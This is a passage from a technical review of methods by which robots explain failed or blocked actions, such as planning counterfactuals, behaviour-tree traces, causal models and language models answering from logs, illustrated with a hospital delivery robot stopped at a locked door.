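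None of this helps much when the robot is at the locked door with 30 units of battery, because the original problem has no plan and adding a constraint can't create one. If the nurse asks, "Why don't you take the lift?", the planner will fail again and she will learn nothing new. To give a useful answer, the program has to force the lift route and also drop the battery reserve. It then finds a plan that uses 22 units and leaves 8, so the robot can answer, "I could get to the ward by the lift, but I'd arrive with 8 units and I have to keep 10." The developers must decide in advance which rules the program may drop. The robot should only report such a plan, not carry it out.

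### Explaining why no plan exists

*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for explaining why a problem has no plan. The method first removes facts from the problem to find out how much detail the explanation needs. Any plan that works in the full problem also works in the simplified one, so if the simplified problem has no plan, the full problem has none either, and the remaining facts are enough to explain why.

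At door D, the program could remove the lock, the battery or both. The method handles only facts that are true or false, so the engineers would have to replace the battery level with facts such as "enough charge for the lift".

| Facts the problem includes | Plans that work |
|---|---|
| Neither the lock nor the battery | Corridor, lift |
| Lock only | Lift |
| Battery only | Corridor |
| Lock and battery | None |

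Only the last row has no plan, so a complete explanation has to mention both the lock and the battery. If the robot says only "Door D is locked", the nurse has just the information in the second row, where the lift still works, and she can reasonably ask why the robot doesn't take it.

The method then looks for where the task becomes impossible. It takes a version of the problem that has a plan, such as the one with only the lock, and lists the subgoals that every plan in that version must reach, which here are getting to the lift and then to the ward. It then tests these subgoals in order in the full problem. If the lift is 9 units away and the rest of the route takes 13, the robot can get to the lift with 21 units left, but it can't reach the ward without using some of its reserve. The answer would be "I can get to the lift, but I can't get from there to the ward and keep 10 units of battery."

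If the program instead goes back to the version with only the battery, the first subgoal it can't reach is the corridor behind door D. Both answers are correct, but each covers only one route. A robot with several possible routes may need to give several answers.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested what kind of explanation people prefer. Participants read a dialogue about moving a package, in which one person has to explain why the other's suggestion won't work. Of 39 participants with valid responses, 37 preferred an explanation that included the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example of a failed plan, over a list of three failed plans. In a second test with 60 valid responses, about three-quarters chose an explanation that included the subgoal, and 44% wanted an example of a failed plan with it. The tests measured preference, not whether such explanations would help a nurse get the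 robot moving again.

A related method, described in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), finds the places every route must pass through and reports the first one the system can't reach. This works well when all routes share a bridge or doorway. The corridor and lift routes share only the ward after door D, so here the method would report little more than that the robot can't get to the ward.

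The nurse may care less about the reason than about what she can do. In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues introduced "excuses" for this purpose, which, as Sreedharan and colleagues describe them, are changes to the initial state or to certain conditions in the model that would make the problem solvable. At door D, there are two obvious ones:

- Unlock the door. The robot can then take the corridor and arrive with 18 units.
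- Add 2 units of charge. The robot can then take the lift and arrive with exactly 10 units.

Neither is clearly smaller, since one changes a lock and the other a battery level. To rank them, the developers would have to score each kind of change, for example by the time it usually takes staff. They would also have to limit which facts the program can change. Otherwise, it could suggest starting with the box already on the ward, which would solve the problem with a single change but be useless in practice. Reducing the reserve from 10 units to 8 would also work, but the hospital may not want its robot to suggest this to a nurse.

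These changes have to come from outside the planner's model of what the robot can do. If the robot had an action for charging itself and could reach a charger, a planner that searched every option would have included a charging stop. An excuse is therefore effectively a request to the people nearby, such as "If someone unlocks door D or gives me 2 more units of charge, I can make the delivery." Sreedharan and colleagues object that excuses don't intuitively explain why a problem is unsolvable, which is fair in general, but the nurse at door D could easily work out the reasons from this request and would also know what to do.

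Another way to make a task possible is to give up part of it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which a user can ask, "How can I make the task solvable?" The system answers with sets of goals, and dropping any one of these sets would make the task possible. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. For example, if a robot has 20 deliveries to make and enough battery for any ten of them, it could leave out any of 184,756 different sets of ten. The robot would have to pick a few sets to mention, or ask which deliveries matter most.

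### Correcting differences between the robot's model and the user's

When a person asks why a robot stopped, it is often because her beliefs differ from the robot's model. The nurse may think that door D is unlocked, or not know about the battery reserve. Model reconciliation finds these differences and explains the ones that matter. If she already knows that the door is locked, for example, the robot only needs to tell her about the reserve.

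In one of Sarwar's examples, a person expects a warehouse robot to follow a certain path, but the robot's map shows an obstacle there that the person doesn't know about. The program explains this failure by reporting the obstacle. Another path looks clear on both the robot's map and the person's, but it fails because the battery drains faster in some parts of the warehouse. The program explains this failure by reporting the battery drain.

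Many of these methods assume that the robot already has a model of what the user believes, which is rarely true. Sreedharan and colleagues instead assume that the user has some simplified version of the robot's model, and look for an explanation that works for every version she might have. This doesn't cover a nurse who thinks there is a third route that isn't in the robot's model.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, instead use the question itself as evidence of what the user believes. Their robot is a wheelchair with an arm, for people with severe motor impairments. Someone who asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" presumably thinks that the robot can see the cup and knows how to grasp it. A language model picks out the object and the action, and the program checks the robot's records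 in four steps:

1. Is this a kind of object the robot knows? If not, the program tells the user.
2. Can the robot already carry out the action? If so, the program says that nothing is stopping it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, the program reports that it hasn't.
4. Is a precondition blocking the action? If so, the program names it. If not, it assumes that the robot was never trained to do this.

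The language model matches words and writes the reply, but the reason comes from the robot's records. The user can correct those records. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because its record lists the drawer as already open, the user can say, "But the drawer is actually closed!" and the program changes the record. If an object is missing, a vision-language model first looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

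Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 cases, each consisting of an image, the robot's records and a user's question, and ran each case three times. The system correctly explained every case in which the robot had failed to locate an object. Its explanations were correct about 79% of the time when a precondition was unmet, and its recovery suggestions were correct about 78% of the time. The same language model did considerably worse on all three measures when it had the image and some general context but not the robot's records.

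Many of the errors with preconditions seem to have come from the names in those records. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on these cases from 79% to 92%. Adjectives also led to errors, as in an early trial where the model concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because the robot had located a green apple.

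These results are promising but preliminary. The percentages for the precondition test are based on only 33 answers from 11 cases. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both marked them. Their marks agreed closely, but neither marker was independent. The researchers also tried the system on the real robot, where it answered all of their questions correctly, but they haven't yet tested it with users.

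Being able to correct the robot would be useful when its record is out of date. After the porter unlocks door D, for example, the nurse can say, "It's open now," and the robot can change the record, plan again and take the corridor. But she could be wrong, and Besch and colleagues don't describe any check on what the user says about a precondition. At door D, a mistake would make the robot waste an attempt to get through. Wrongly telling a robot arm that a container of hot water was closed could be more serious.

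### What a correct calculation can still get wrong

If the software works properly, the answers in this section are true of the planning model. In that model, the lift route leaves 8 units however the question is worded. Answers that a language model guesses from a picture of the corridor have no such guarantee. But an answer that is true of the planning model can still mislead the nurse in several ways.

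The planner may have failed to find a plan that exists. Krarup and colleagues note that planning with numerical quantities is undecidable, so no program can settle every such problem, and planners also run out of time or memory. Sarwar points out that when a planner for a hybrid system returns nothing, it isn't clear whether the problem has no plan or the planner couldn't find one. The thesis proposes a separate analysis to prove that no plan exists within set bounds. A program can easily check both routes at door D, but in a hospital with hundreds of doors, "I couldn't find a route in the time I had" may be the more accurate answer.

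The program can also answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner share the same names for objects and actions. A nurse who asks, "Why not go round the back?" may mean the lift, a service corridor or a route outside the building. If the program picks the wrong one, it will correctly explain a route she didn't ask about. A language model doing the translation poses a similar risk. As a simple precaution, the robot can name the alternative in its reply ("If I took the lift, …") so that the nurse can notice the mistake.

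Even with the right question, the model may not match the world. The lock may have changed, a sensor may have given a false reading, or the heavy box may push battery use on the lift route above 22 units. The calculation would be just as exact in each case. The robot can present the lock as an entry in its record and the battery figure as an estimate, for example by saying, "I estimate that the lift route would take 22 units."

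Computing an answer can also take too long. The planner must solve a new problem for each contrastive question, and explaining why no plan exists can involve solving many. Sreedharan and colleagues timed their method on five standard sets of planning problems, assuming that the program didn't know what the user believed. It took an average of 0.8 seconds for problems about lifts, but 365 seconds for problems about a planetary rover. A nurse is unlikely to wait six minutes in a corridor for an explanation. The robot could start working on answers to the most likely questions as soon as it stops, before anyone asks.

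Finally, the planner may not have ordered the stop. If the safety controller stopped the robot because of a trolley, a program that uses only the planning model will still explain in detail why the robot can't make the delivery, without mentioning the trolley. Before using any of these methods, the program needs to check the log to see which component stopped the robot.

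## Tracing the step that failed during execution

If the log shows that the execution layer stopped the robot, a program can look for the step that failed. This is fairly easy for a robot that runs a behaviour tree, because every part of the tree returns a result that the program can record.

### How a behaviour tree runs

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe the standard design. At regular intervals, the software sends a signal called a tick to the root, the node at the top of the tree. The tick passes down the branches from left to right, and each node it reaches runs and returns a status. The nodes at the ends of the branches, called leaves, do the work:

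- A condition checks a fact and returns success or failure.
- An action carries out a command. It returns success or failure when it finishes, and "running" until then.

The nodes above the leaves control what runs next:

- A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed. It succeeds only if they all do.
- A fallback runs its children in order until one succeeds or is still running. It fails only if they all fail.

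A sequence therefore suits steps that must all work, and a fallback suits alternatives. The hospital robot's tree could use both:

- Deliver the box (sequence)
  - Box on board? (condition)
  - Get to the ward (fallback)
    - Corridor route (sequence)
      - At least 22 units of battery? (condition)
      - Door D unlocked? (condition)
      - Drive down the corridor (action)
    - Lift route (sequence)
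      - At least 32 units of battery? (condition)
      - Take the lift (action)
  - Hand over the box (action)

When the robot has 30 units of battery and the door is locked, the box check succeeds and the fallback starts the corridor route. The battery check on that route succeeds, but the door check fails, so the route fails. The fallback then tries the lift route, which fails at its own battery check. Because both routes have failed, the fallback fails, the root fails and the robot stays where it is.

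A program starts at the root and follows the failures down. It follows only the failed child of a failed sequence, because the sequence stopped there, but every child of a failed fallback, because they all had to fail. At door D, this leads to two leaves, the door check and the lift's battery check. The robot can answer, "I can't take the corridor because my record lists door D as locked, and I can't take the lift because I need 32 units and have 30." A program that reported only the last leaf to fail would mention only the battery.

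The tree keeps ticking after the robot stops. If the record for door D changes to "unlocked", the next tick will start the corridor action. The program therefore has to save each node's status with a timestamp. Otherwise, a nurse who asks why the robot stopped two minutes ago will get an answer based on the tree's current state.

Some robots now combine such trees with a language model. In *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses among skills such as navigating or photographing an object. Each skill is a fixed behaviour tree that rechecks its conditions on every tick. When a condition fails, the tree stops the skill and can send the model the condition that failed. In a test on a four-legged robot with a simulated battery level of 9%, the tree prevented navigation from starting, and the model reported the battery limit and abandoned the task.

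When the researchers interrupted the moving robot in tests, its commanded speed typically fell to zero 19 milliseconds after the software accepted the interruption. When the task continued, the model chose its next action more than three seconds later. As with a stop by a safety controller, the model can reliably report the cause only if the tree sends it that information.

### Finding the change that would have altered the decision

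A trace shows which checks failed, but a nurse may want to know what would have made the robot act differently. Love and colleagues find this by changing recorded facts and computing what the tree would have done.

Their program first turns the tree into a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a rule for calculating it. The model records whether each node ran, what it returned and, for an action node, which action it chose. Many of the rules follow from the tree's structure. For example, the lift route runs only if the corridor route fails. Engineers add the facts that each leaf reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another. Because facts can change during a tick, the model has separate copies of them for different moments.

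Suppose the nurse asks, "Why didn't you drive down the corridor?" The program then:

1. Restores the recorded values from the moment in question.
2. Keeps only the parts of the model that could have affected whether the corridor action ran.
3. Changes one value at a time and recalculates everything that depends on it.
4. Saves each change that would have made the corridor action run.
5. Tries changing two values together if no single change works, then three, up to a set limit.

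Raising the battery level to 40 makes no difference, because the door check still fails. Changing either the door record to "unlocked" or the result of the door check to "success" makes the corridor action run. The program returns both reasons, though "the door check failed" gives the nurse little extra information.

If a user asks why the robot took neither route, the program finds that either an unlocked door or 32 units of battery would have been enough. At door D, these two changes match the "excuses" that a program can compute from the task plan.

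The search stops at the smallest number of changes that works, so it can miss a better option. If the robot has only 20 units of battery, raising the level to 32 is enough to let it take the lift. The program would report this single change and stop, without reporting that the robot could take the corridor with just 22 units if someone also unlocked the door. The program also tests only selected values of a continuous quantity. If it tried battery levels in steps of 10, it would report that 40 units would have been enough, rather than 32.

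The word "temporal" in the paper's title refers to causes further back in time. The nurse can ask why the record listed the door as locked, and the program can search again, this time for the tick in which that record last changed.

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran each randomly generated tree twice, changing one starting fact between runs. If the robot behaved differently, the program had to explain the first difference, and its answers had to include the changed fact. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the answers included the changed fact in all 687. They also included it in all 196 such cases in a simulated memory exercise led by a robot using a 33-node tree. Explanations for the exercise took 0.5 seconds on average and 1.3 seconds at most.

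The perfect score is unsurprising because changing the fact back restores the original behaviour, and the search tries every single change in an accurate model. The test mainly shows that the program builds the model correctly and runs quickly. It doesn't show that engineers can write an accurate model of a hospital, or that people can use the answers. For the memory exercise, the program returned an average of about 10 unranked explanations per question, and as many as 37.

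Love and colleagues also gave two language models the same information. The best combination of model and prompt included the changed fact in 53% of its answers, but comparing the methods on this measure favours the search, which can list dozens of reasons. When the better model had to give a single reason, the search had also found that reason 59% of the time. Both models were fairly small and ran on one computer, and much stronger ones are now available. The smaller model's results are still a useful warning, because with one of the prompts it cited facts that didn't exist in 188 of 190 runs.

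The program can find out what a leaf would have returned by running it again with different inputs. This is harmless for a battery check, but a real robot can't drive down a corridor just to answer a question, so engineers would have to supply a model of what that action would do.

### Turning a failed check into a sentence

Once the program has found the failed step, it can fill in a sentence template. Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, did this for a robot whose software stores its beliefs in a readable form and carries out actions from written scripts. When someone gives the robot a command, it makes checks that correspond to four types of failure:

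- Action ignorance: the robot has no script for the action.
- Obligation failure: the robot believes that this person isn't authorized to give the command.
- Condition failure: a fact that the script requires is false, according to the robot's beliefs.
- Execution failure: the action starts but doesn't produce the expected result.

The order affects the answer. If the nurse isn't authorized to send the robot to the ward and door D is also locked, she will hear only about the authorization. She could get permission and then find that the robot still won't move.

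The researchers wrote four templates, which combine the goal, the action that failed and the reason.

| Contents | Example at door D |
|---|---|
| Goal and action | I cannot deliver the box because I cannot take the corridor. |
| Goal and reason | I cannot deliver the box because door D is locked. |
| Goal, required action and reason | I cannot deliver the box because to deliver something I must take the corridor, but door D is locked. |
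| Goal, required action, failed action and reason | I cannot deliver the box because to deliver something I must take the corridor, and I cannot take the corridor because door D is locked. |

The first template doesn't tell the nurse what to fix, and people in the researchers' video study were worse at choosing a solution when they heard it. The last two are wrong for this robot, since it can take the lift instead of the corridor if it has enough battery. The templates fit a script with one way to reach the goal. For a script with a fallback, the program would need a template that lists every alternative and why each one failed.

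Templates are predictable but can sound stiff. Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, instead have a language model reword the failure reports from the robot's software. The rewording can make the answer easier to read, but it reintroduces the risk of confabulation.

Execution failures are the hardest of the four to explain. In an example from Thielstrom and colleagues, a robot has checked that its path is clear, but its motors don't engage. The cause could be a fault in the motors or something in the surroundings, but the robot has recorded only that the expected result didn't occur.

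### When the action itself fails

To explain a physical failure, the program needs information about how details of an action affect its outcome. In *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), a robot learns this from simulation. In one of the paper's two tasks, a robot stacks one cube on another, and the upper cube sometimes falls off.

The researchers first chose what to record: the upper cube's sideways and front-to-back offsets from the lower cube, the height of the drop, the colours of both cubes and whether the upper cube stayed on. They then simulated 20,000 drops with random values. A program used the results to learn a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each effect. The network linked the offsets and the height to success, but not the colours, so the robot will never give a cube's colour as the reason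 a stack failed.

The random values help separate causes from coincidences. If the robot had always dropped red cubes from higher up, red cubes would have fallen more often even though their colour had no effect.

After a failure, the program looks for the nearest state in which the robot would probably have succeeded. It tries changing one variable, then several together, until the predicted chance of success exceeds 80%. The explanation is the difference between that state and what happened. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from 5 cm, 1.5 cm off centre, with a predicted success rate of 58%. The predicted rate was 91% for the next lower range of heights, 3.2 to 4.5 cm, so the robot explained that it had stacked the cube too high.

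Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that the order of the search determines which explanation comes first. The explanation "too high" therefore describes one change that would probably have helped, and it doesn't mean the sideways position was fine.

The researchers then compared the network's predictions with trials on real robots. In 2022, they reported a simulation-to-reality accuracy of 70% for stacking cubes, averaged over two robots, and 72% for the second task, dropping a ball into a container. This accuracy measures how closely the predicted chances of success matched the real success rates. The researchers didn't measure how many of the explanations were correct.

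Prediction errors can still produce bad explanations. Real cubes began to fall at lower drop heights than the simulation predicted. If the network gives a failed drop a 90% chance of success, the search will still return a neighbouring state that passes the 80% limit. The robot might then say that the cube was too far to the left when the real problem was the height.

According to Love and colleagues, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro later extended the method to sequences of actions by recording the state at several moments instead of only at the failure. This could help when an early mistake causes a later failure, such as when a loose grip makes the robot drop a box at the ward. The extended method still learns from simulation and explains only failures, so it wouldn't cover a decision such as choosing the corridor over the lift.

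### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose door D is open, but its lock sensor reads "locked". The robot stops in front of the doorway, and the nurse asks why.

The trace is the same as before. The counterfactual is also correct, because the robot would have driven through if its record had listed the door as unlocked. But the nurse can see that the door is open. As with an out-of-date record, the trace matches what the robot believes, but nothing in it shows that the belief is wrong.

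A second source of information could expose the error. If the door is closed and the robot is 1 m away from it, the laser scanner should measure about 1 m straight ahead. A measurement of 8 m, the distance to the far end of the corridor, would suggest that the door is open.

Marfil and colleagues propose a way to make such comparisons automatically. The robot runs a simulator alongside its real sensors and looks for a cause when the predicted and measured values differ. It replays the event in the simulator with each possible cause and keeps the cause whose simulation best matches the recorded measurements. At door D, it would simulate a closed door and an open one, and only the open door would produce a measurement of 8 m. Their example is an imagined robot that hits a pothole and spills its load, so the method's reliability on a real robot has yet to be shown.

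The robot also has to decide which source to trust. Suppose the door is equally likely to be open or locked at this hour, and the lock sensor is wrong 2% of the time. On its own, the sensor's report leaves a 2% chance that the door is open. Suppose also that the scanner measures a clear doorway 95% of the time when the door is open, but only 0.1% of the time when it is closed. A clear measurement is then 950 times as likely with an open door. If the two devices fail independently, the odds that the door is open become:

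(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.95 / 0.001) ≈ 19 to 1

The chance that the door is open is now about 95%. These figures are invented, but they show how a second measurement can outweigh a sensor that is usually right. The robot could say, "My record lists door D as locked, but my scanner measures a clear path through it. The lock sensor may be faulty."

Love and colleagues' program can't make this calculation, because it assumes that the same inputs always give the same result. They suggest replacing the fixed values in their model with probabilities, as in Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's network.

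The scanner wouldn't help if the door were closed but unlocked, since it would measure 1 m whether or not the door was locked. The robot would need the log from the hospital's door system, a report from another robot that had just gone through, or permission to push the door. If the faulty sensor updates the record every second, it will soon change a manual correction back to "locked" and the robot will stop again.

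A false report can also lead the trace to the wrong step. Hübel and colleagues simulated faults in which the robot reported that it had arrived but was at the wrong viewpoint. If the robot then fails to photograph an object, the trace will list navigation as successful and photography as failed, so an operator who trusts it will inspect the camera. Comparing the robot's position with the intended viewpoint would reveal the earlier mistake.

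### Causes and reasons outside the tree

A trace can include only what the engineers represented. If a wet floor makes the wheels slip, the tree may show only that "Drive down the corridor" failed. Love and colleagues show that gaps in the causal model have a similar effect. If the model doesn't list the door record among the facts that a sensor-reading action can change, the program can't trace a false "locked" record back to that action. It will give the record as a cause but find no earlier cause.

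The tree also omits the designer's reasons. The lift route's condition stores only the total of 32 units, so if the nurse asks why it is 32, she can't learn from a trace that 10 of those units are a reserve, or why the hospital wants one. The reserve may be there so that the robot can reach a charger, or because the battery gauge is inaccurate. These reasons could lead to different decisions about whether staff may override the limit in an emergency.

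Engineers could partly solve this by writing a reason beside each condition, for example "10 units reserved for returning to the charger". The robot could quote the note when asked, but should present it as the designer's explanation, because the tree never uses the note when it runs. If the hospital later installs a charger on the ward, the condition will still stop the robot, but the note will be out of date.

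## Language models that answer from logs and video

Before a program can compute an answer from a task plan or a behaviour tree, engineers have to formally describe the robot's facts, actions and conditions. A language model can instead answer from the short debugging messages that most robots already log, which makes the method easy to add to an existing robot. But the model can report a cause reliably only if a message records it and the program passes that message to the model. Otherwise, the model may make up a cause.

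### From fixed queries to language models

People were querying robots' logs well before large language models became common. The CoBots, service robots at Carnegie Mellon University, travelled more than 1,000 km through the university's buildings, much of it out of their developers' sight. Marquart (2016), in *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, reports that the researchers began to wonder what the robots did while unobserved. They worked on having the robots describe their routes in words, giving developers more detail than visitors.

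*Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes a program that lets people ask about a robot's logs directly. The program translates a question into one operation, such as a maximum, an average or a total, and a set of filters. For example, it answers "How long does it usually take you to escort visitors to the lab?" with the average time over all escort tasks that ended at the lab's room number. If the program doesn't recognise a phrase, it asks the user what it means and stores the reply. By the end of a 133-question test, it was handling about five in seven questions without asking for help or making a mistake.

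The program also gives "checkable answers", which include enough of the calculation for the user to verify the result. If someone asks about its shortest task, the robot gives the duration, 42 seconds, and the times at which it left one office, passed a second and reached a third. This detail also lets a reader catch an error in one of the paper's own examples, where the robot reports 14 tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.5 seconds. Dividing the total by the number of tasks gives an average of 154.5 seconds.

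These operations cover time and distance, so they can't explain a stop. The CoBots' logs recorded whether the robot's path was blocked, but someone would have had to write a new operation for each kind of cause. Language models removed that need. *Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for robots running ROS 2, in which the model receives the robot's logs and answers the user's question. Love and colleagues point out that its developers presented it as suitable for any ROS 2 robot but tested it only on navigation.

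### How log messages reach the model

A robot can produce far more messages than a language model can take as input. The CoBots' programs exchanged messages on more than 50 channels at 60 per second. If every channel ran at that rate, the log would grow by over 10 million messages an hour, most of them numbers such as wheel speeds.

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with this by giving the model only the parts of the log that seem relevant:

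1. Before anyone asks a question, a program divides the log into pieces. It computes an embedding for each piece, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. When a question arrives, the program computes an embedding for it in the same way and picks the pieces whose embeddings are most similar.
3. The language model receives the question and these pieces and writes the answer.

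*Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026), which presents a memory system for fleets of robots, expresses the assumption behind this as a formula:

p(A | H, Q) ≈ p(A | R, Q)

Here Q is the question, A is an answer, H is the robot's whole history and R is the part of it that the program retrieved. The formula means that the model should be about as likely to give any particular answer from R as from H. That holds only if R contains what the answer depends on.

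Suppose the hospital robot's log contains these messages, and at 14:06 the nurse asks, "Why did you stop at the door?"

| Time | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Navigation | Arrived at door D |
| 14:02:11 | Door record | Door D: locked |
| 14:02:12 | Planner | Corridor rejected: door D locked |
| 14:02:12 | Planner | Route 2 rejected: predicted charge 8, minimum 10 |
| 14:02:13 | Planner | No plan found |
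| 14:05:40 | Fleet system | Porter cancelled delivery at door D |

If the program retrieves four messages, it will probably choose the four that mention door D. The message about route 2 contains none of the nurse's words and doesn't identify route 2 as the lift. The model would then have no evidence about the battery and would most likely answer that the door is locked. That answer would be incomplete because the program left out a message that was in the log.

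The model could also use the four messages to blame the stop on something that happened after it. The porter cancelled the delivery more than three minutes after the robot stopped, but a cancellation is a very plausible reason for a robot to stand still. The risk is greater if the program lists messages by similarity and leaves out their times. Even with times, the order can be wrong if the fleet system's clock runs a few minutes behind the robot's, so the engineers have to keep the clocks synchronised as well as sort the messages by time.

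A program can avoid some of these problems by selecting messages by time, such as those from the ten seconds before the robot stopped. This would find both rejected routes and exclude the cancellation, but it would miss earlier causes, such as a faulty update to the door record an hour before. The length and position of the window also matter. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) give their language model a description of what the robot did in the past five minutes. With that window, a nurse who asked at 14:20 would get an answer based on five minutes in which the robot stood still.

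Another option is to let the model search more than once. *Industrial ReMEmbR* describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, one of which can be the log search. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has released ROSA, an agent that lets operators question ROS robots in ordinary language. An agent that retrieved the message "No plan found" could then search for the planner's other messages from the same second and find the information about route 2. But it might not run that second search, because "the door is locked" already seems like a complete explanation.

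Images in the robot's memory raise a similar problem. If the program stores a written caption for each image, it has to write the caption before anyone has asked a question. "A corridor with a door" would be a reasonable caption, but it omits whether the door was ajar. *Industrial ReMEmbR* therefore stores no captions. When someone asks a question, its agent can query a vision-language model about any memory it retrieves, with a question such as "Is the door open?"

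### When the log doesn't contain the cause

A search can't find an event that the robot didn't log. In the example, if the planner had recorded only "No plan found", without its reasons for rejecting either route, a language model would probably connect that message to the door record and give the door as the cause. The model would be guessing, although its explanation would be half right.

One system from Love and colleagues uses known text patterns to discard repetitive and irrelevant navigation messages before it gives the rest to a language model. This is sensible, since a robot may repeat a routine message thousands of times. But a program that holds the robot still because of a trolley might also repeat its message for as long as the trolley is there, so the filter could discard the reason for the stop. Keeping one copy of each repeated message, with the times it first and last appeared,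 would be safer.

A retrieval program can also be set to return only pieces above a minimum similarity, so that it returns nothing when nothing fits. Ordinary retrieval always returns a fixed number of pieces, however poor the match. Gebellí and colleagues use such a minimum when searching a memory of what each user already knows about the robot, which they use to shorten explanations. In a log search, an empty result would let the robot reply, "I have no record of why I stopped." If the minimum is too high, though, the robot will give that reply even when the reason is in the log.

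Gebellí and colleagues designed their system partly for a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to the staff's phones, where staff can also ask for explanations. A nurse at door D would want something similar. But the researchers were studying how to adapt explanations to each user, so they assumed that the root causes were already available and tested the system with simulated users and events. Their results therefore don't show how often such an interface would find the right cause on a working ward.

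### Choosing which component explains the stop

HEXAR, the system from Love and colleagues, tries to reduce guesswork by giving each part of the robot its own explainer. A selector then chooses which explainer should answer. The researchers built it for a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which carried out household tasks in a studio apartment. Its software had five parts, and the researchers used a different method for each:

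- The explainer for the task planner is a language model that receives the user's instruction, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each step.
- The explainer for navigation is a language model that receives filtered messages from Nav2 and a list of examples of what can go wrong.
- The robot can ask a person for help, and the explainer for this skill uses a causal model like the one for behaviour trees, with a language model to word the result.
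- The explainer for speech has a single template, for when the robot runs out of time before it finishes a sentence.
- The explainer for pizza recommendations calculates which ingredient had the most influence on the robot's choice.

The selector first checks the robot's latest plan. If the plan was invalid, the selector chooses the planner's explainer, and if a step failed, it chooses the explainer for that step. If it finds neither problem, it uses a language model to choose the explainer that best fits the question.

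To test HEXAR, the researchers set up 20 situations that might need an explanation. Some were failures, such as an obstacle blocking the way or a person refusing to help. In others, the robot behaved oddly or did nothing wrong. The researchers ran each situation with three different instructions, which gave 60 recorded runs. They asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, so HEXAR produced 180 explanations in total.

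The researchers compared the system with two simpler ones that used the same recordings. One gave all the logs and other data to a single language model. The other ran all five explainers every time and had a language model combine their answers. Three of the researchers graded the explanations without knowing which system had produced them. They counted an explanation as accurate only if it contained the root cause and no false statements.

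| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Accurate overall | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The two simpler systems were about equally accurate but made different errors. The single language model more often missed the root cause, while the combined system usually found it but then added something untrue. In one run, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR correctly answered, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." The combined system also gave this reason, but added that the robot's plan had wrongly left out a trip to the kitchen to pick up the coffee.

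Most of these additions came from the planner's explainer, which described faults in plans that had none. A question like "Why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong, which may have led the model to report a fault. A user who heard both the real cause and the false one would see no difference between them, and might unplug the robot and then waste time correcting a plan that was fine.

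The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR's explainers were also language models. It had more trouble when the robot asked people for help, a skill with many conditions that can fail. HEXAR's causal model found the reason for those failures much more reliably. This suggests that engineers could get much of the benefit by writing causal models for only the most complicated parts of a robot.

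HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the one exception, the planner had left out the step of taking a book to the living room. When asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the system chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. This was a fairly good way to fail, since the user at least knew that the robot had no answer.

The test favoured HEXAR in some respects. The researchers knew the 20 situations when they tested the system, and in most of them a single component was responsible. When a step failed, its status indicated which explainer the selector should use. On other robots, the component that reports a failure may not be the one that caused it. For example, the Collision Monitor may hold the robot still while navigation reports the lack of progress. The selector would then choose the navigation explainer, which could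 mention the obstacle only if the Collision Monitor's messages were in its logs.

This version of HEXAR also chooses only one explainer per question, so its answer would be incomplete when two components contribute to a stop, as they can at door D. Love and colleagues' general design allows several explanations to be combined, but their combined system shows the danger of doing so carelessly. An engineer would need a way to combine only the relevant explainers.

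The test used the same fairly small language model throughout, with 14 billion parameters, so that everything could run on a consumer graphics card. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with the full logs, but it still couldn't recover a cause that no component had recorded.

### Giving the model facts to put into words

A program can work out the facts and use the language model only to phrase them, instead of having the model find the cause. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) takes the facts from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations with rules for deriving new facts. This ontology extends the one used in the earlier comparisons of plans for fetching tea or cola.

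Researchers recorded 18 runs of a task in which a robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases for computer drives. When the robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left that case to the person. For each run, a program recorded the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was unsure. It classified each value as typical if it fell within the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs, and as atypical otherwise.

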